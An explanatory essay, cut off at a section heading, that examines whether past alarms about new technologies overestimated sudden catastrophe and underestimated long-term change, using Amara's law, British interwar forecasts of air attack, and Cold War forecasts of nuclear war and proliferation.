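# Whether past alarms about new technologies overestimated immediate catastrophe and underestimated long-term change

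## The claim and how it can be tested

Many new technologies have prompted public warnings. Textile workers in early industrial England feared that machines would take away their living. British ministers in the 1930s feared that bombers would wreck London at the start of a war, and in the 1970s some biologists feared that moving genes between organisms might create new diseases. A common reading of this history is that people expected sudden disasters that did not happen and missed the slower changes that followed. This reading matters because people use it to judge new warnings.

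The claim combines two hypotheses, either of which can be true without the other. The first is that people who raise alarms about a technology overestimate *immediate catastrophe*, meaning large, sudden harm within months or a few years of its arrival or use. The second is that people in general underestimate *long-run transformation*, meaning change in how people live, work, fight or govern that builds up over decades.

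The claim has two parts, and either can be true without the other. If people dread a technology that kills nobody and has changed very little thirty years later, they overestimated the catastrophe but did not underestimate the long-term change. If the first accident is as bad as predicted and the technology then reorganizes working life in ways hardly anyone foresaw, the warnings were accurate but long-term expectations were far too low. Some people accept that fears run high but reject the claim about long-term change. The book *Future Hype* argues that people overestimate new inventions and underestimate the ones they grew up with, such as the car, electricity and concrete. If that is right, expectations of a new device are too high over decades as well as over months.

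### Amara's law

The hypothesis about transformation is usually called Amara's law. Roy Amara (1925–2007) was an American engineer who joined the Stanford Research Institute in 1952 and became president of the Institute for the Future, a non-profit forecasting group, in 1970. According to the now-standard sentence, people "tend to overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run" but expect too little of it in the long run. A colleague's obituary of Amara, *Roy Amara, forecaster, RIP* (Boing Boing, 2008), opens with that sentence but gives no source or date for it.

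The date of Amara's remark is uncertain. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* gives 1978 without citing a source. Farnam Street's *Gates' Law* says he made it to colleagues in the 1960s, but also says it is unclear who first made the statement, when, or in what words. The fullest account is Paul Saffo's, in a footnote to Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…*. Saffo, who worked under Amara from 1984, expected the first instance to be in a report from the 1960s or maybe the 1970s, but was certain only that he had written the idea down in his own research journals in the mid-1980s. He added that Amara did not name the law, was a little uncomfortable with the name, and thought of it as a heuristic.

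The wording is also uncertain. In June 2001, Richard Dalton of the Institute wrote to a newsletter that had attributed a version of the saying to Saffo. Dalton credited Amara instead and mentioned "some disagreement" among the staff about the exact words. Atkins (2001), in *Amara's law*, copied the email to a mailing list. A mailing-list message from the year before, *Re: Reintroduction* (Jones, 2000), includes an "Amara's Law" about the impact of change in general and doesn't mention technology. Institute staff were therefore crediting Amara by 2001, in words close to today's, but the earlier dates are either based on memory or given without a source.

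The idea was in print by 1965, when J.C.R. Licklider, a psychologist who became one of the main figures in early computing, wrote in *Libraries of the Future* that people "overestimate what can be done in one year" and underestimate what can be done in five or ten years. Futility Closet quotes his sentence alongside Amara's. Licklider called it "a modern maxim", which suggests that it was already in circulation, and Saffo thought that vaguer forms went back to the early 1900s. Later versions include one by Bill Gates, which the quotation collection WIST (2023) traces to the 1996 edition of *The Road Ahead*, and one by the novelist Arthur C. Clarke, which Jones remembered but could not find.

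| Version | What people misjudge | Overestimate over | Underestimate over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licklider, 1965 | what they can get done | 1 year | 5 or 10 years |
| Amara, date uncertain | the effect of a technology | "the short run" | "the long run" |
| Clarke, as Jones recalled | how different the world will be | 5 years | 50 years |
| Gates, 1996 | what will happen | 2 years | 10 years |
| Ridley on Amara | the impact of an innovation | 10 years | 20 years |

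These versions disagree about where the long run begins. According to Licklider and Gates, people expect too little of the next ten years. According to Ridley, they still expect too much at ten years and get it right at about fifteen. Almost any forecast that missed at ten years therefore fits one version or another, and Amara's own wording, which has no numbers, fits all such forecasts. A fair test of the law has to fix the horizon before anyone looks at the outcome, so this report ties immediate catastrophe to months or a few years and long-run transformation to decades.

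### From effects to harms

Amara's saying is about effects, good or bad. Saffo thinks Amara's own contribution was stating the pattern crisply and connecting it with business forecasting. The usual illustrations are mostly about hopes and disappointments. Ridley cites Bill Clinton, who greeted the draft human genome in 2000 by imagining a generation that would know cancer only as a constellation. He also cites the economist Paul Krugman, who predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had mattered no more to the economy than the fax machine. Neither man was warning of a danger, so applying Amara's law to alarms needs a separate argument.

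*Amara's Law*, an economist's 2026 column on Digitopoly, offers the beginnings of an explanation for why people overestimate a technology's short-run effects and underestimate its long-run ones. It argues that enthusiasts overlook short-run obstacles, since a product that works in the laboratory still has to get through procurement, compatibility checks, staff training and users' established habits. They also overlook how changes accumulate in the long run, as thousands of firms and users experiment in parallel and build on one another's work. The column's main example is digital music. MP3 compression made it practical to send songs over a network, but licences and workable payment models did not yet exist. After the legal battles over the file-sharing service Napster, an observer could reasonably have concluded that people had exaggerated the technology's impact. Over the next two decades,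 subscriptions and streaming reorganised how people make, find and pay for music.

This reasoning applies to only some harms. Machines can put people out of work only as fast as employers buy them, install them and rearrange the work around them, so friction should delay mass unemployment just as it delays profits. But once an air force has its bombers, one order is enough to cause the harm, and the column's account of friction gives no reason to expect a delay. Amara's law therefore gives much more reason to discount the timetable of an alarm about widespread use than that of an alarm about a single use.

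Warnings also differ from hopeful forecasts in that people who believe a warning try to prevent what it predicts, whereas a hopeful forecast attracts people who want to make it come true.

### Alarms and panics

In this report, an *alarm* is a public claim, right or wrong, that a technology will cause serious harm. A *technology panic* is an alarm that someone has judged, usually afterwards, out of proportion to the danger.

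Calling an alarm a "panic" therefore means judging that it was exaggerated, which requires estimating how large the danger was and comparing that estimate with what people said at the time. A writer who gathers "panics" and concludes that panics tend to be exaggerated is reasoning in a circle, because the cases were chosen for being exaggerated. This problem may affect the collections of past panics discussed later.

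People sometimes judge an alarm excessive before the outcome is known. When the computer scientist Bill Joy warned about new technologies that might copy themselves, Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, replied that without social context such threats loom "out of proportion" while solutions seem insignificant. They blamed the tunnel vision of most technological prophecy, which ignores how society and technology shape each other. They also agreed with Joy that it was vital to recognise the problems. Their reply states the hypothesis about catastrophe well, but it is an argument about what will happen, so it cannot count as a case in which an alarm turned out to be excessive.

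The absence of a predicted disaster does not show whether the warning was mistaken either. The warning may have been a *false alarm*, about a harm that would not have occurred even if nobody had acted, or a *self-defeating forecast*, which failed because people acted on it. The two look similar in hindsight because in both cases a warning is followed by some spending and little harm. To tell them apart, historians must judge the *counterfactual*, or what would have happened had people acted otherwise, and they often have little evidence beyond comparisons with places that did less.

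The opposite error is a *missed harm*, a serious harm that people did not foresee, or foresaw and dismissed. Slow harms are the obvious candidates. In *Blindsided by Change*, Olson and Rejeski (2017) contrast abrupt threats that demand an immediate response, such as an oil spill, with slow threats, in which barely noticeable changes add up to large impacts. They consider most environmental problems to be slow threats. A history that covers only alarms will leave out any missed harm that nobody raised an alarm about.

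### Five questions for each case

"Was the alarm right?" is too coarse a question, since a forecast has several parts and they can fail separately. Every case below therefore faces the same five questions:

1. Was the date right?
2. Was the size right, in deaths, jobs, money or whatever unit the forecaster used?
3. Was the *form of harm* right? This means who suffers, how, and through what chain of causes, as distinct from how many and when.
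4. Was the extent of disruption right? This means how far people had to change their lives, institutions or policies, whatever the count of direct victims.
5. Did action on the alarm change the outcome?

Date and size bear directly on the hypothesis about catastrophe. Disruption bears on the hypothesis about transformation when it lasts for decades, but a short upheaval can be severe without causing much lasting change. Form is part of neither hypothesis, and popular accounts tend to omit it. It may still matter most to anyone deciding what to do, because preparing for a flood does little to protect a town from a fire.

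A warning can be wrong about when a disaster will happen and how many people it will kill, but right about the long-term change. In an invented example, a city starts to pipe a new heating gas into its houses. An engineer warns that within two years explosions will kill 10,000 people, and that a third of the residents will have to leave the old centre. For eight years nothing happens, and the newspapers mock him. In the ninth year a row of houses explodes and 40 people die. The council cuts off the gas to the old centre, which has no other heating, and a third of the residents move away for good.

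The engineer got the date wrong by seven years and overestimated deaths by a factor of 250, but he correctly predicted the form of harm and the disruption. Someone who checked only the deaths would call the episode a panic, while a family that had to move would probably remember him as the man who predicted the disruption.

The example changes if the council had fitted safety valves in half the houses after the warning, and all 40 deaths occurred in the other half. If the valves worked perfectly and the houses were otherwise alike, about 80 people might have died without them. Acting on the alarm would then have changed the outcome and made the forecast partly self-defeating, but prevention would not explain the gap between 80 deaths and the 10,000 forecast. Real cases seldom have such a clear comparison group, so the answer to the fifth question is usually the least certain of the five.

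### The choice of cases

Judging a new alarm by past ones is an example of a general forecasting method. The forecaster picks a *reference class*, the set of past cases to compare with the new one, and works out the *base rate*, how often an outcome occurred in that class. If 3 of 20 comparable alarms had come before a disaster, the base rate would be 15 per cent, and the forecaster would start from there and adjust for how the new case differs.

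People are poor at consulting past outcomes unprompted. A familiar example is the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. Conversable Economist's *The planning fallacy or how I ever get anything done* (2021) reports that scientists and writers underestimate the time a project needs even after repeatedly missing their own schedules, and that engineers have done the same with repairs to power stations. In these cases the past outcomes are available. For technology alarms, there is no agreed list of past outcomes to consult, and the answer depends heavily on who draws up the list.

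The cases here are British forecasts of air attack before 1939, nuclear weapons, nuclear power, machines and unemployment, recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different sources), the Year 2000 computer bug, and leaded petrol together with the motor car. Each has recorded forecasts specific enough to check against events. Leaded petrol is included because people underestimated its harm, and choosing only famous scares would have decided the question in advance.

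The seven cases were hand-picked, not randomly sampled, so they can't provide a base rate. They are subject to *selection effects*, which are distortions that arise because some cases are more likely than others to be seen or recorded. Dramatic warnings leave more records than mild ones. Forecasts with numbers and dates are easier to check than vague ones, but the people who make them may well be the overconfident ones. The cases can still refute a claim about what always happens, since that takes only one good counterexample, and they can show how forecasts go wrong. Estimating how often alarms in general prove excessive requires larger samples, which have selection effects of their own.

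## British forecasts of air attack before 1939

In the 1920s and 1930s British officials, and much of the public, expected the next war to open with an air attack on London that would kill hundreds of thousands of people within weeks. Some called it the "knock-out blow", because they thought it would force Britain to surrender. Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told Parliament in 1932 that "the bomber will always get through". The government kept most of its estimates secret, but novels, films and newspapers gave the public much the same picture, according to the historian Brett Holman in Airminded's *Facing Armageddon*. The secret estimates and the arithmetic behind them survive, so we can see where they went wrong.

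### Fifty casualties a ton

German aeroplanes made eighteen raids on London in 1917 and 1918, sixteen of them at night. The night raids killed 270 people and injured 818. The Air Staff, who planned for the Royal Air Force, estimated that the night raiders had dropped 21 tons of bombs, which gives 52 casualties a ton. In 1924 they rounded this to 50 for any densely populated area and assumed that a third of the casualties would die. *The Expected Attack*, the first chapter of Titmuss's official history of Britain's wartime social services (1950), traces this estimate through fifteen years of planning.

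The Air Staff had little other evidence, but the number was unreliable even as a record of 1917–18. Titmuss points out in his next chapter, *The Expected Consequences*, that another official history put the weight of the bombs at about 24.5 tons, and that 130 of the casualties came from anti-aircraft shells and 28 from a rush to a shelter. Those corrections reduce the rate to 38 casualties a ton. The choice of raids mattered even more, since the rate was 16 a ton for the whole country over the whole war but 121 for the two daylight raids on London.

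Estimates of the tonnage of bombs an enemy could drop kept rising. In 1922 Lord Balfour, who was presiding over the Committee of Imperial Defence (the body that coordinated defence planning), thought an enemy could drop 75 tons a day on London. The Air Staff's figure for a day's bombing reached 150 tons in 1934 and 644 tons in 1937. By 1939 the Air Ministry was telling other departments to allow for 700 tons a day over the first fortnight, and it thought the Germans might attempt 3,500 tons in the first twenty-four hours. Officials multiplied each new tonnage by fifty to estimate casualties. According to Titmuss, by 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where that multiplier came from.

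The best-known result dates from that year, when the Committee was considering compensation for civilians. It assumed that an attack would last sixty days, kill 600,000 people and injure 1,200,000. Working backwards recovers the tonnage:

- 1,800,000 casualties ÷ 50 casualties a ton = 36,000 tons
- 36,000 tons ÷ 60 days = 600 tons a day

This is close to the Air Staff's 644. The forecast therefore combined a guess about the German air force with the effects of 21 tons of bombs, scaled up about 1,700 times. It also assumed that the last ton would hurt as many people as the first, although a city under such an attack would soon hold far fewer people.

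In late 1938 the Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department raised the multiplier to 72 casualties a ton, relying on reports that 42 tons of bombs had caused 3,000 casualties in Barcelona that March, during the Spanish Civil War. About six months later the Home Office received figures covering nearly the whole war in Barcelona, which showed that 730 tons had caused only 17.2 casualties a ton. This rate turned out to be almost exactly right for British cities. Titmuss could not tell from the files whether all the departments concerned saw the new figures, or how those that did interpreted them.

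Other news from Spain seemed to confirm the worst forecasts. The Basque government said that the German raid on Guernica in 1937 had killed 1,654 people, and newspapers abroad accepted the figure. In *Inflated by Air*, Corum (1998) considers 300 to 400 deaths more likely. The government's figure would mean about 41 deaths per ton of bombs, several times the rate in the deadliest European raids of the Second World War.

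### Burials, troops and psychiatrists

Government departments took these numbers seriously. The Home Office expected mass burials and the burning of bodies in lime, because coffins would have needed 20 million square feet of timber a month. The Ministry of Health sent local authorities a million burial forms in April 1939, and its estimates of the hospital beds needed ranged from 1 million to 2.8 million. The government also expected gas attacks. Edgar Jones reports in *Air raids and the crowd* (2016) that it issued 38 million gas masks in the autumn of 1938.

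Politicians and officials also worried about how survivors would react. In 1931 a planning committee suggested a police cordon round London to prevent a panic flight. Winston Churchill told the Commons in 1934 that bombing would drive at least 3 or 4 million people out of the capital into open country. By the Munich crisis of September 1938, the Commissioner of Police was asking for some 17,000 regular troops to control the exodus and keep order at stations. In October a group of eighteen psychiatric authorities warned the Ministry of Health that mental casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. On the government's figures for killed and wounded, that would have meant 3 to 4 million cases of panic, hysteria and other neurotic conditions in the first six months.

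The fear that morale would collapse had even less evidence behind it than the casualty multiplier. Titmuss went through many thousands of government papers and found almost no sign that this fear rested on much besides instinct. There was also some evidence against it. In May 1939 the professor of psychiatry in Barcelona told the Ministry that the civil war had brought no marked increase in acute psychoses or neuroses there.

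### Where the forecast went wrong

*Arithmetic of Stress*, a later chapter of Titmuss's history, sets the forecasts beside the event. The main comparisons are these:

| | Forecast | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First mass attack on London | at the outbreak of war | September 1940, a year later |
| Bombs on London | about 10,000 tons in a fortnight | about 8,200 tons by December 1941 |
| Casualties per ton in large cities | 50 to 72 | 15 to 20 |
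| Civilians killed in Britain | 600,000 in sixty days | about 60,000 in the whole war |
| Houses destroyed | at least 500,000 in a year | about 222,000 in the whole war |

The error about the weight of attack was mostly an error about speed. Over the whole war some 71,000 tons fell on the United Kingdom, about twice the 36,000 tons that the 1937 estimate implies. But the Germans took more than five years to deliver them. The Air Staff had expected Germany to have 1,710 bombers by April 1939, whereas American investigators later put its serviceable bombers at 840 at the start of the Battle of Britain in 1940. (Serviceable aircraft are always fewer than those on the books, so the true overestimate was smaller than this comparison suggests.)

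The planners' casualty rate was about three times too high for the large cities it was meant to cover. A ton of high explosive dropped at night on a large British city killed four or five people and injured ten to fifteen, most of them slightly. Corum puts the error at a factor of twenty, but he compares a formula for crowded cities with deaths from every bomb that fell in a whole campaign, including those that fell in fields and small towns. A similar calculation for Britain, with 295,000 casualties from 71,000 tons, gives about four casualties a ton. The bombing did far less harm than the planners had expected, partly because they overestimated casualties in cities and partly because so many of the bombs fell elsewhere.

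Together, these two errors produce the difference in scale. In Airminded's *The expected holocaust*, Holman calculates that the forecast attack would have been about ten times as destructive as all the bombing Britain suffered, and about a hundred times as intense as the worst month of that bombing.

The forecasts were most wrong about how civilians would behave. About 5,000 people from the East End walked out to Epping Forest in September 1940, and a few people talked of rioting, but *The Challenge of London's Homeless*, Titmuss's chapter on the raids, finds no signs of panic. The government offered transport to everyone who wanted to leave Silvertown, a badly hit district between the docks and the river, but only about 2,900 people accepted. Many East Enders then refused to move to other parts of London. Durodie, Jones and colleagues find little evidence in *Civilian Morale During the Second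 World War* that admissions for mental illness rose appreciably, though they leave open whether more people had stress-related physical complaints such as dyspepsia. A review of Titmuss's book, *Problems of Social Policy*, adds that suicides fell and recorded drunkenness dropped by more than half.

This is weaker evidence about panic than it looks, because Londoners never faced the attack the psychiatrists had in mind. Durodie, Jones and colleagues attribute civilian resilience partly to the public's active role in its own defence, but also, in *Public Panic and Morale*, to the German bombers' inability to deliver a concentrated attack over a wide area. Titmuss similarly thought that if the bombing had been as early and as heavy as officials feared, events might not have refuted their anxiety so emphatically.

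### Did precautions save London?

If evacuation and shelters prevented most of the expected deaths, the forecast helped prevent what it predicted, and the forecasters deserve credit. Titmuss thought these measures might explain part of the gap between the forecast and the actual toll. Casualties per head in the outer boroughs were about a third of those in the centre, so moving people even a short distance helped a good deal. Shelters also saved lives, but nobody has a figure for how many.

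Evacuation can explain only part of the gap between the multiplier of 50 casualties a ton and the rate of about 20 in the most crowded parts of London in the first half of 1941. If casualties rise in proportion to the number of people living in an area, evacuation alone would have had to remove three-fifths of the population to produce that drop. The government's scheme covered 3.5 million people in all the vulnerable areas of England. Even if all of them had come from London, its population of 9 million would have fallen by only about two-fifths. Barcelona, where British precautions played no part, had a rate of 17.2. The multiplier would probably have been much too high even if no one had left London or dug a shelter.

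The switch from day to night raids also explains little. Planners had expected the Germans to attack by day, and day raids caused about 50% more casualties per ton than night raids, but the planners had based their multiplier on night raids.

Air defence is a better candidate for a precaution that changed the outcome, because it affected how many bombs the Germans could deliver. By the start of the war a bomber could fly from the coast to London in about ten minutes, and without radar, defenders could seldom detect it before it crossed the coast. The radar chain set up by 1939 gave them 30 to 40 minutes' warning. Radar and fast fighters together blunted the German daylight offensive in 1940. Holman stresses that radar came from a deliberate search for a defence against bombers, so the alarm deserves some of the credit. He also thinks that a sudden, massive attack in September 1939 could have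 been much worse than the Blitz (the bombing of British cities from September 1940 to May 1941), though Germany did not have the forces for one. British planners had a year of war in which to prepare, which they could not have counted on.

### The people without homes

Officials preparing for deaths from air raids gave little thought to people who would survive but have nowhere to live. Titmuss estimates that for every civilian killed, bombing drove thirty-five from their homes. One ton of high explosive on a large city destroyed about ten houses, made another twenty-five temporarily uninhabitable and slightly damaged eighty more. For each ton of bombs, the planners had greatly overestimated deaths and underestimated damage to houses.

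By the end of June 1941, bombing had made about 2.25 million people homeless, for anything from a day to more than a month. This total counts some people more than once. The London region accounted for about 1.4 million of it, and roughly one person in six there was made homeless at least once.

Government planners overlooked the homelessness that bombing would cause, although several people had foreseen it. *Preparations*, Titmuss's chapter on the care of the homeless, describes a government report from September 1936 on the effects of a 500-pound bomb in a street of middle-class houses. The report predicted that the blast would bring down three or four houses on either side and cause minor damage to about a hundred, and that people sheltering below ground might well escape unhurt. This was very close to what happened in 1940. But the report circulated two years before the Ministry of Health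 took responsibility for homeless people, and the Ministry did not grasp its importance. In July 1937 the chairman of another committee drew attention to "the neglected problem of homeless persons", but ministers again failed to see its importance.

Funding arrangements also weakened preparations for people bombed out of their homes. The government gave this work to the local authorities that ran the poor law, the old system of relief for the destitute, and expected them to pay for their own residents out of local taxes. In July 1939 London County Council asked permission to buy blankets for its rest centres, the halls and schools where bombed-out people were to wait. Officials refused, arguing that blankets would tempt people to stay too long. They assumed most of the homeless would find somewhere else to live within hours.

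Nineteen days after the first heavy raid, 25,000 people were living in London's rest centres. In one school in Stepney, 200 to 300 people shared seven washbasins and used ten pails and coal scuttles as lavatories. The services improved quickly, but they had to improvise most of the improvements during the raids. By mid-1941 the London region had 780 rest centres with room for 105,000 people, and repairers had patched up over a million houses.

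Titmuss suggests that the scale of the expected slaughter helped lead officials to overlook the ordinary needs of families who lost their houses, and that they overlooked them more as the forecasts grew worse. The forecast was badly wrong about the kind of harm as well as the amount, and overestimating deaths seems to have contributed to underestimating homelessness. Halving or quartering the casualty estimate would have reduced the order for coffins without giving officials a reason to order more blankets.

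### Hamburg, Dresden and Tokyo

The death toll across Europe suggests that people in the 1930s had reason to fear bombing. *The Bombers and the Bombed* (Overy, 2013) puts the number of Europeans killed by bombing at around 600,000, while The Irish Times' *Wreaking havoc from the skies over Europe* puts it at about 500,000. The Committee of Imperial Defence had expected roughly as many deaths in Britain alone, but within sixty days rather than nearly six years.

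Single attacks came closer to what the planners had feared. By their formula, 3,500 tons of bombs on London in the first twenty-four hours would have killed about 58,000 people. The offensive against Hamburg in July 1943 killed some 37,000 and destroyed over 60 per cent of the city's homes, according to The Spectator's *The Bombing War by Richard Overy* (2013). Stephenson's *The Bombing War* (2013) gives about 25,000 dead as the current estimate for Dresden in February 1945. Ten nights after Dresden, a raid on the much smaller city of Pforzheim killed 17,600 people and destroyed 83 per cent of its urban area, according to the London Review of Books' *The Bombing War*. The incendiary raid on Tokyo of 9 March 1945 exceeded the London forecast, killing 83,793 people and burning out a quarter of the city's buildings, according to Japanese records cited with the U.S. Strategic Bombing Survey's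 *The effects of the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, Japan* (1947).

By Corum's figures, the raids on Hamburg killed about 7.5 people per ton of bombs and those on Dresden between 7 and 10, well above the British rate but only about half of the 17 that the Air Staff had assumed. The raids also did not produce the political result that believers in the knock-out blow expected, since Germany fought on for nearly two years after Hamburg. But a fleet of bombers could, as forecast, wreck a great city and kill tens of thousands of its people in a few days, even before nuclear weapons. This took larger fleets, heavier aircraft and far more incendiaries than Germany could send in 1940. The Ju 88, Germany's most effective bomber, carried up to 2.5 tons, while the British Lancaster of 1942 could carry up to 10.

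The official forecast was much less accurate about what Britain faced in 1939 than about the destruction bombing could eventually cause. A Londoner who had survived the Blitz would have been right to reject the official figures in 1941, but dismissing the whole alarm would have been a bad mistake, given what bombers did to other cities over the next four years.

### The fear at Munich

The forecast also affected events before any bombs fell. In September 1938 Britain and France agreed at Munich that Germany could take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. Churchill, who opposed the agreement, later wrote that ministers "had to imagine the most frightful scenes of ruin and slaughter in London" if they quarrelled with Hitler. The Admiralty warned the Cabinet after the crisis that air attacks on London might bring "a temporary paralysis" of parts of the government. Harold Macmillan,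 then a backbencher and later prime minister, compared how people thought about air warfare in 1938 with how they thought about nuclear war in the 1960s.

The French were at least as frightened. Corum quotes an air force general who predicted during the Munich crisis that French cities would lie in ruins, and a cabinet member who expected the slaughter of women and children. A third of Parisians left the city. Holman counts Munich as a major "defence panic", his term for a scare about an outside threat that spreads through the press as moral panics do.

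This is good evidence that fear of bombing weighed on both governments. It is much weaker evidence that the fear decided the outcome, because it does not show what ministers would have done with an accurate estimate. They had other reasons to avoid war, including slow rearmament and, in Britain, worries about the economic recovery. To the extent that fear did determine the decision, Britain and France gave way to the threat of an attack that Germany did not yet have the bombers to carry out.

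## Nuclear weapons and the forecasts of war and proliferation

British planners in the 1930s did not know how many people a ton of bombs would kill. After August 1945 it was clear that a single aircraft could wreck a city, and forecasters asked instead whether anyone would use nuclear weapons again, how soon, and how many countries would build them. No country has used one in war since Nagasaki. Nine countries have them in 2026, while President Kennedy feared there would be ten by 1970.

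### Forecasts of nuclear war

Predictions of a third world war began as soon as the second had ended. *Atomic Obsession* (Mueller, 2010) collects many of them to argue that fear of nuclear weapons has been excessive. The American diplomat Joseph Grew wrote in 1945 that a future war with the Soviet Union was "as certain as anything in this world". Before China tested a bomb in 1964, the director of the CIA said that nuclear war would become "almost inevitable" once China had one. Around 1960 the strategist Herman Kahn doubted that the world could avoid a cataclysm until 2000, or perhaps even 1965, unless people thought harder about strategy. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that the world was moving towards a strategic nuclear war and that nothing could be done about it. In his 1981 farewell address, quoted in Humphrey (1982), Jimmy Carter also treated the use of nuclear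 weapons as only a matter of time.

Most of these forecasts have no date, so no number of peaceful years can prove them wrong. C.P. Snow, an English novelist with scientific training and twenty years' experience as a government official, did give a date in his 1960 address *The Moral Un-Neutrality of Science*. He reasoned that a dozen or more states could acquire nuclear weapons in about six years, and that if enough states made enough weapons, some would blow up "through accident, or folly, or madness". Accepting limits on nuclear arms, starting with an agreement to stop tests, carried some risk, he said, but the alternative was a certainty: "Within, at the most, ten years, some of those bombs are going off."

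Snow's certainty therefore depended on there being no agreement on tests, a faster arms race between the superpowers, and other countries joining in. Mueller's preface repeats the "certainty" and the ten years without any conditions, and a later chapter mentions only the arms race. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing everywhere except underground. The superpowers kept building, and China got its bomb within Snow's six years, but the "several other states" he expected to join it did not. His conditions were only partly met, so the fact that the disaster did not happen in the next decade was not a clean test of his forecast.

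Snow's confidence was still unjustified. He was right that a small chance, repeated often enough, becomes a near-certainty. But how long that takes depends on the size of the chance, which he did not estimate, so his argument supported ten years no better than a hundred.

### What 81 years without a nuclear war prove

Suppose that the chance of nuclear war is the same every year and call it *p*. The chance of getting through *n* years without one is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the chance of no war in the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 is 0.99 multiplied by itself 81 times, or about 44 per cent. Other yearly risks give these results:

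| Yearly risk of war | Chance of war within ten years | Chance of no war in 81 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 92% |
| 1% | 10% | 44% |
| 3.6% | 31% | 5% |
| 6.7% | 50% | 0.4% |
| 20.6% | 90% | about 1 in 126 million |

A forecast that nuclear war was 90 per cent likely in any given decade was almost certainly wrong. Even a 50 per cent chance per decade is very hard to reconcile with the absence of such a war so far. But a yearly risk of 3.6 per cent, or nearly one in three per decade, is only just at the threshold where statisticians usually reject a hypothesis, and a yearly risk of 1 per cent is easily consistent with the record. If that 1 per cent risk continued for another 81 years, nuclear war would be more likely than not over that period.

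Eight decades of peace also provide little evidence for distinguishing a small risk from a very small one. Someone who began by thinking 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent equally plausible should now prefer the lower figure by only about two to one (92 to 44).

The real risk has surely varied from year to year. Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's adviser, reported that the president put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 at between one in three and even. If one in three was right, those two weeks carried as much risk as forty ordinary years at 1 per cent a year. A run of calm years would then be a poor guide to the next crisis. The calculation is also subject to a selection effect, because people can make it only in a world that has survived, and this matters again for AI.

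In *The psychological power of nuclear weapons*, Wellerstein (2016) uses an old philosophical example to show why a long period without nuclear war doesn't guarantee that one will never happen. A chicken concludes from long experience that the farmer will always feed it, until one day the farmer cuts off its head. The chicken had seen many feedings but didn't know why the farmer was feeding it. To judge the risk of nuclear war better, we need evidence about how one might start as well as a count of the years without one.

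### Mueller and the close calls

Mueller thinks such evidence points to a low risk. In his view, the leading countries had strong reasons to avoid another world war after 1945 and would have avoided one even without the bomb. He points out that the Cold War ended when Soviet leaders gave up their revolutionary ideology, while both sides' arsenals were as large as ever. He also cites an estimate that the United States spent between $5.5 trillion and $10 trillion on nuclear weapons during the Cold War, and he believes this was mostly to deter an attack that nobody was planning.

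Mueller also shows that public fear did not track the number of weapons. An American index of magazines listed more than 400 articles a year on nuclear topics from 1961 to 1963, but only about 120 in 1967. The count averaged 71 a year between 1972 and 1978, then rose to 665 in 1983. Both superpowers had built most of their long-range missiles during the years of low coverage. Mueller attributes the revival of fear largely to a NATO plan to station a few hundred shorter-range missiles in Europe and to some alarming remarks by Ronald Reagan and his secretary of state.

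These counts are good evidence that public anxiety is a poor measure of danger. But people can also worry too little, and they may have done so in the 1970s. Mueller's argument about leaders' motives is persuasive for a war that somebody chooses to start. Snow, however, feared accident and folly, and for those risks the close calls matter more than leaders' motives.

On 27 October 1962 American destroyers dropped signalling charges on a Soviet submarine near Cuba without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to a member of the crew, the exhausted captain ordered the torpedo made ready, and another senior officer, Vasili Arkhipov, helped to calm him. In November 1979 American warning screens showed a simulated Soviet attack as a real one. In September 1983 Soviet satellites reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged this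 to be a false alarm, which sunlight on clouds had caused.

A sceptic can fairly say that the safeguards held every time, and that in each case several more people would have had to make mistakes before a war began. Nobody knows how often a different officer would have decided differently. If there were ten such incidents, the chance of getting through all of them without war was about 60 per cent if each had a 5 per cent chance of ending in war, and about 90 per cent if each had a 1 per cent chance. The close calls do not show where in that range the risk lay, but they make it hard to believe that it was ever negligible.

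Wellerstein adds that worry helped to prevent war, and asks rhetorically what would have become of the world if the American and Soviet leaders had felt no such fear in 1962. The Cuban crisis is a plausible case of fear making two leaders more careful, which would make some forecasts of war partly self-defeating. But it doesn't vindicate Snow's deadline, because to act cautiously in 1962 a leader had to believe that war was possible and would be terrible, but didn't have to think it certain by 1970. Wellerstein concludes that people have feared the atom too much, too little and just enough at different times. He thinks Americans were too relaxed about the bomb in the late 1940s and overcorrected in the 1950s.

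### Fifteen or twenty nuclear powers by 1975

Forecasts of the number of nuclear powers are easier to check, because many included both a number and a date. In a presidential debate in October 1960, Kennedy mentioned indications that 10, 15 or 20 nations would have "a nuclear capacity" by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). In February 1963 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told him that at least eight new nuclear powers might emerge within a decade. A month later, Kennedy made a widely quoted forecast, saying he was "haunted by the feeling that by 1970, unless we are successful", there might be 10 nuclear powers instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963).

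| Forecast | For the year | Nuclear powers forecast | Actual number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kennedy, October 1960 | 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| McNamara, February 1963 | 1973 | at least 12 | 6 |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 1970 | 10 | 6 |
| Kennedy, March 1963 | 1975 | 15 or 20 | 7 |
| Leonard Beaton, 1966 | 1995 | 32 | 8 |

The actual counts include Israel from the late 1960s, though it has never declared its weapons, and India from its 1974 test. The nuclear-armed states in 2026 are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. South Africa built a few bombs and dismantled them. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up the weapons they inherited when the Soviet Union dissolved.

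Kennedy's forecast for 1975 was therefore too high by a factor of two or three, and more than fifty years later the world has still not reached his figure for 1970. But his forecast included the condition "unless we are successful", just as Snow's included the missing conditions. Asked whether he still had any hope of a test ban, Kennedy gave the forecast as his reason for persisting with the talks.

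### Sixty years of proliferation forecasts

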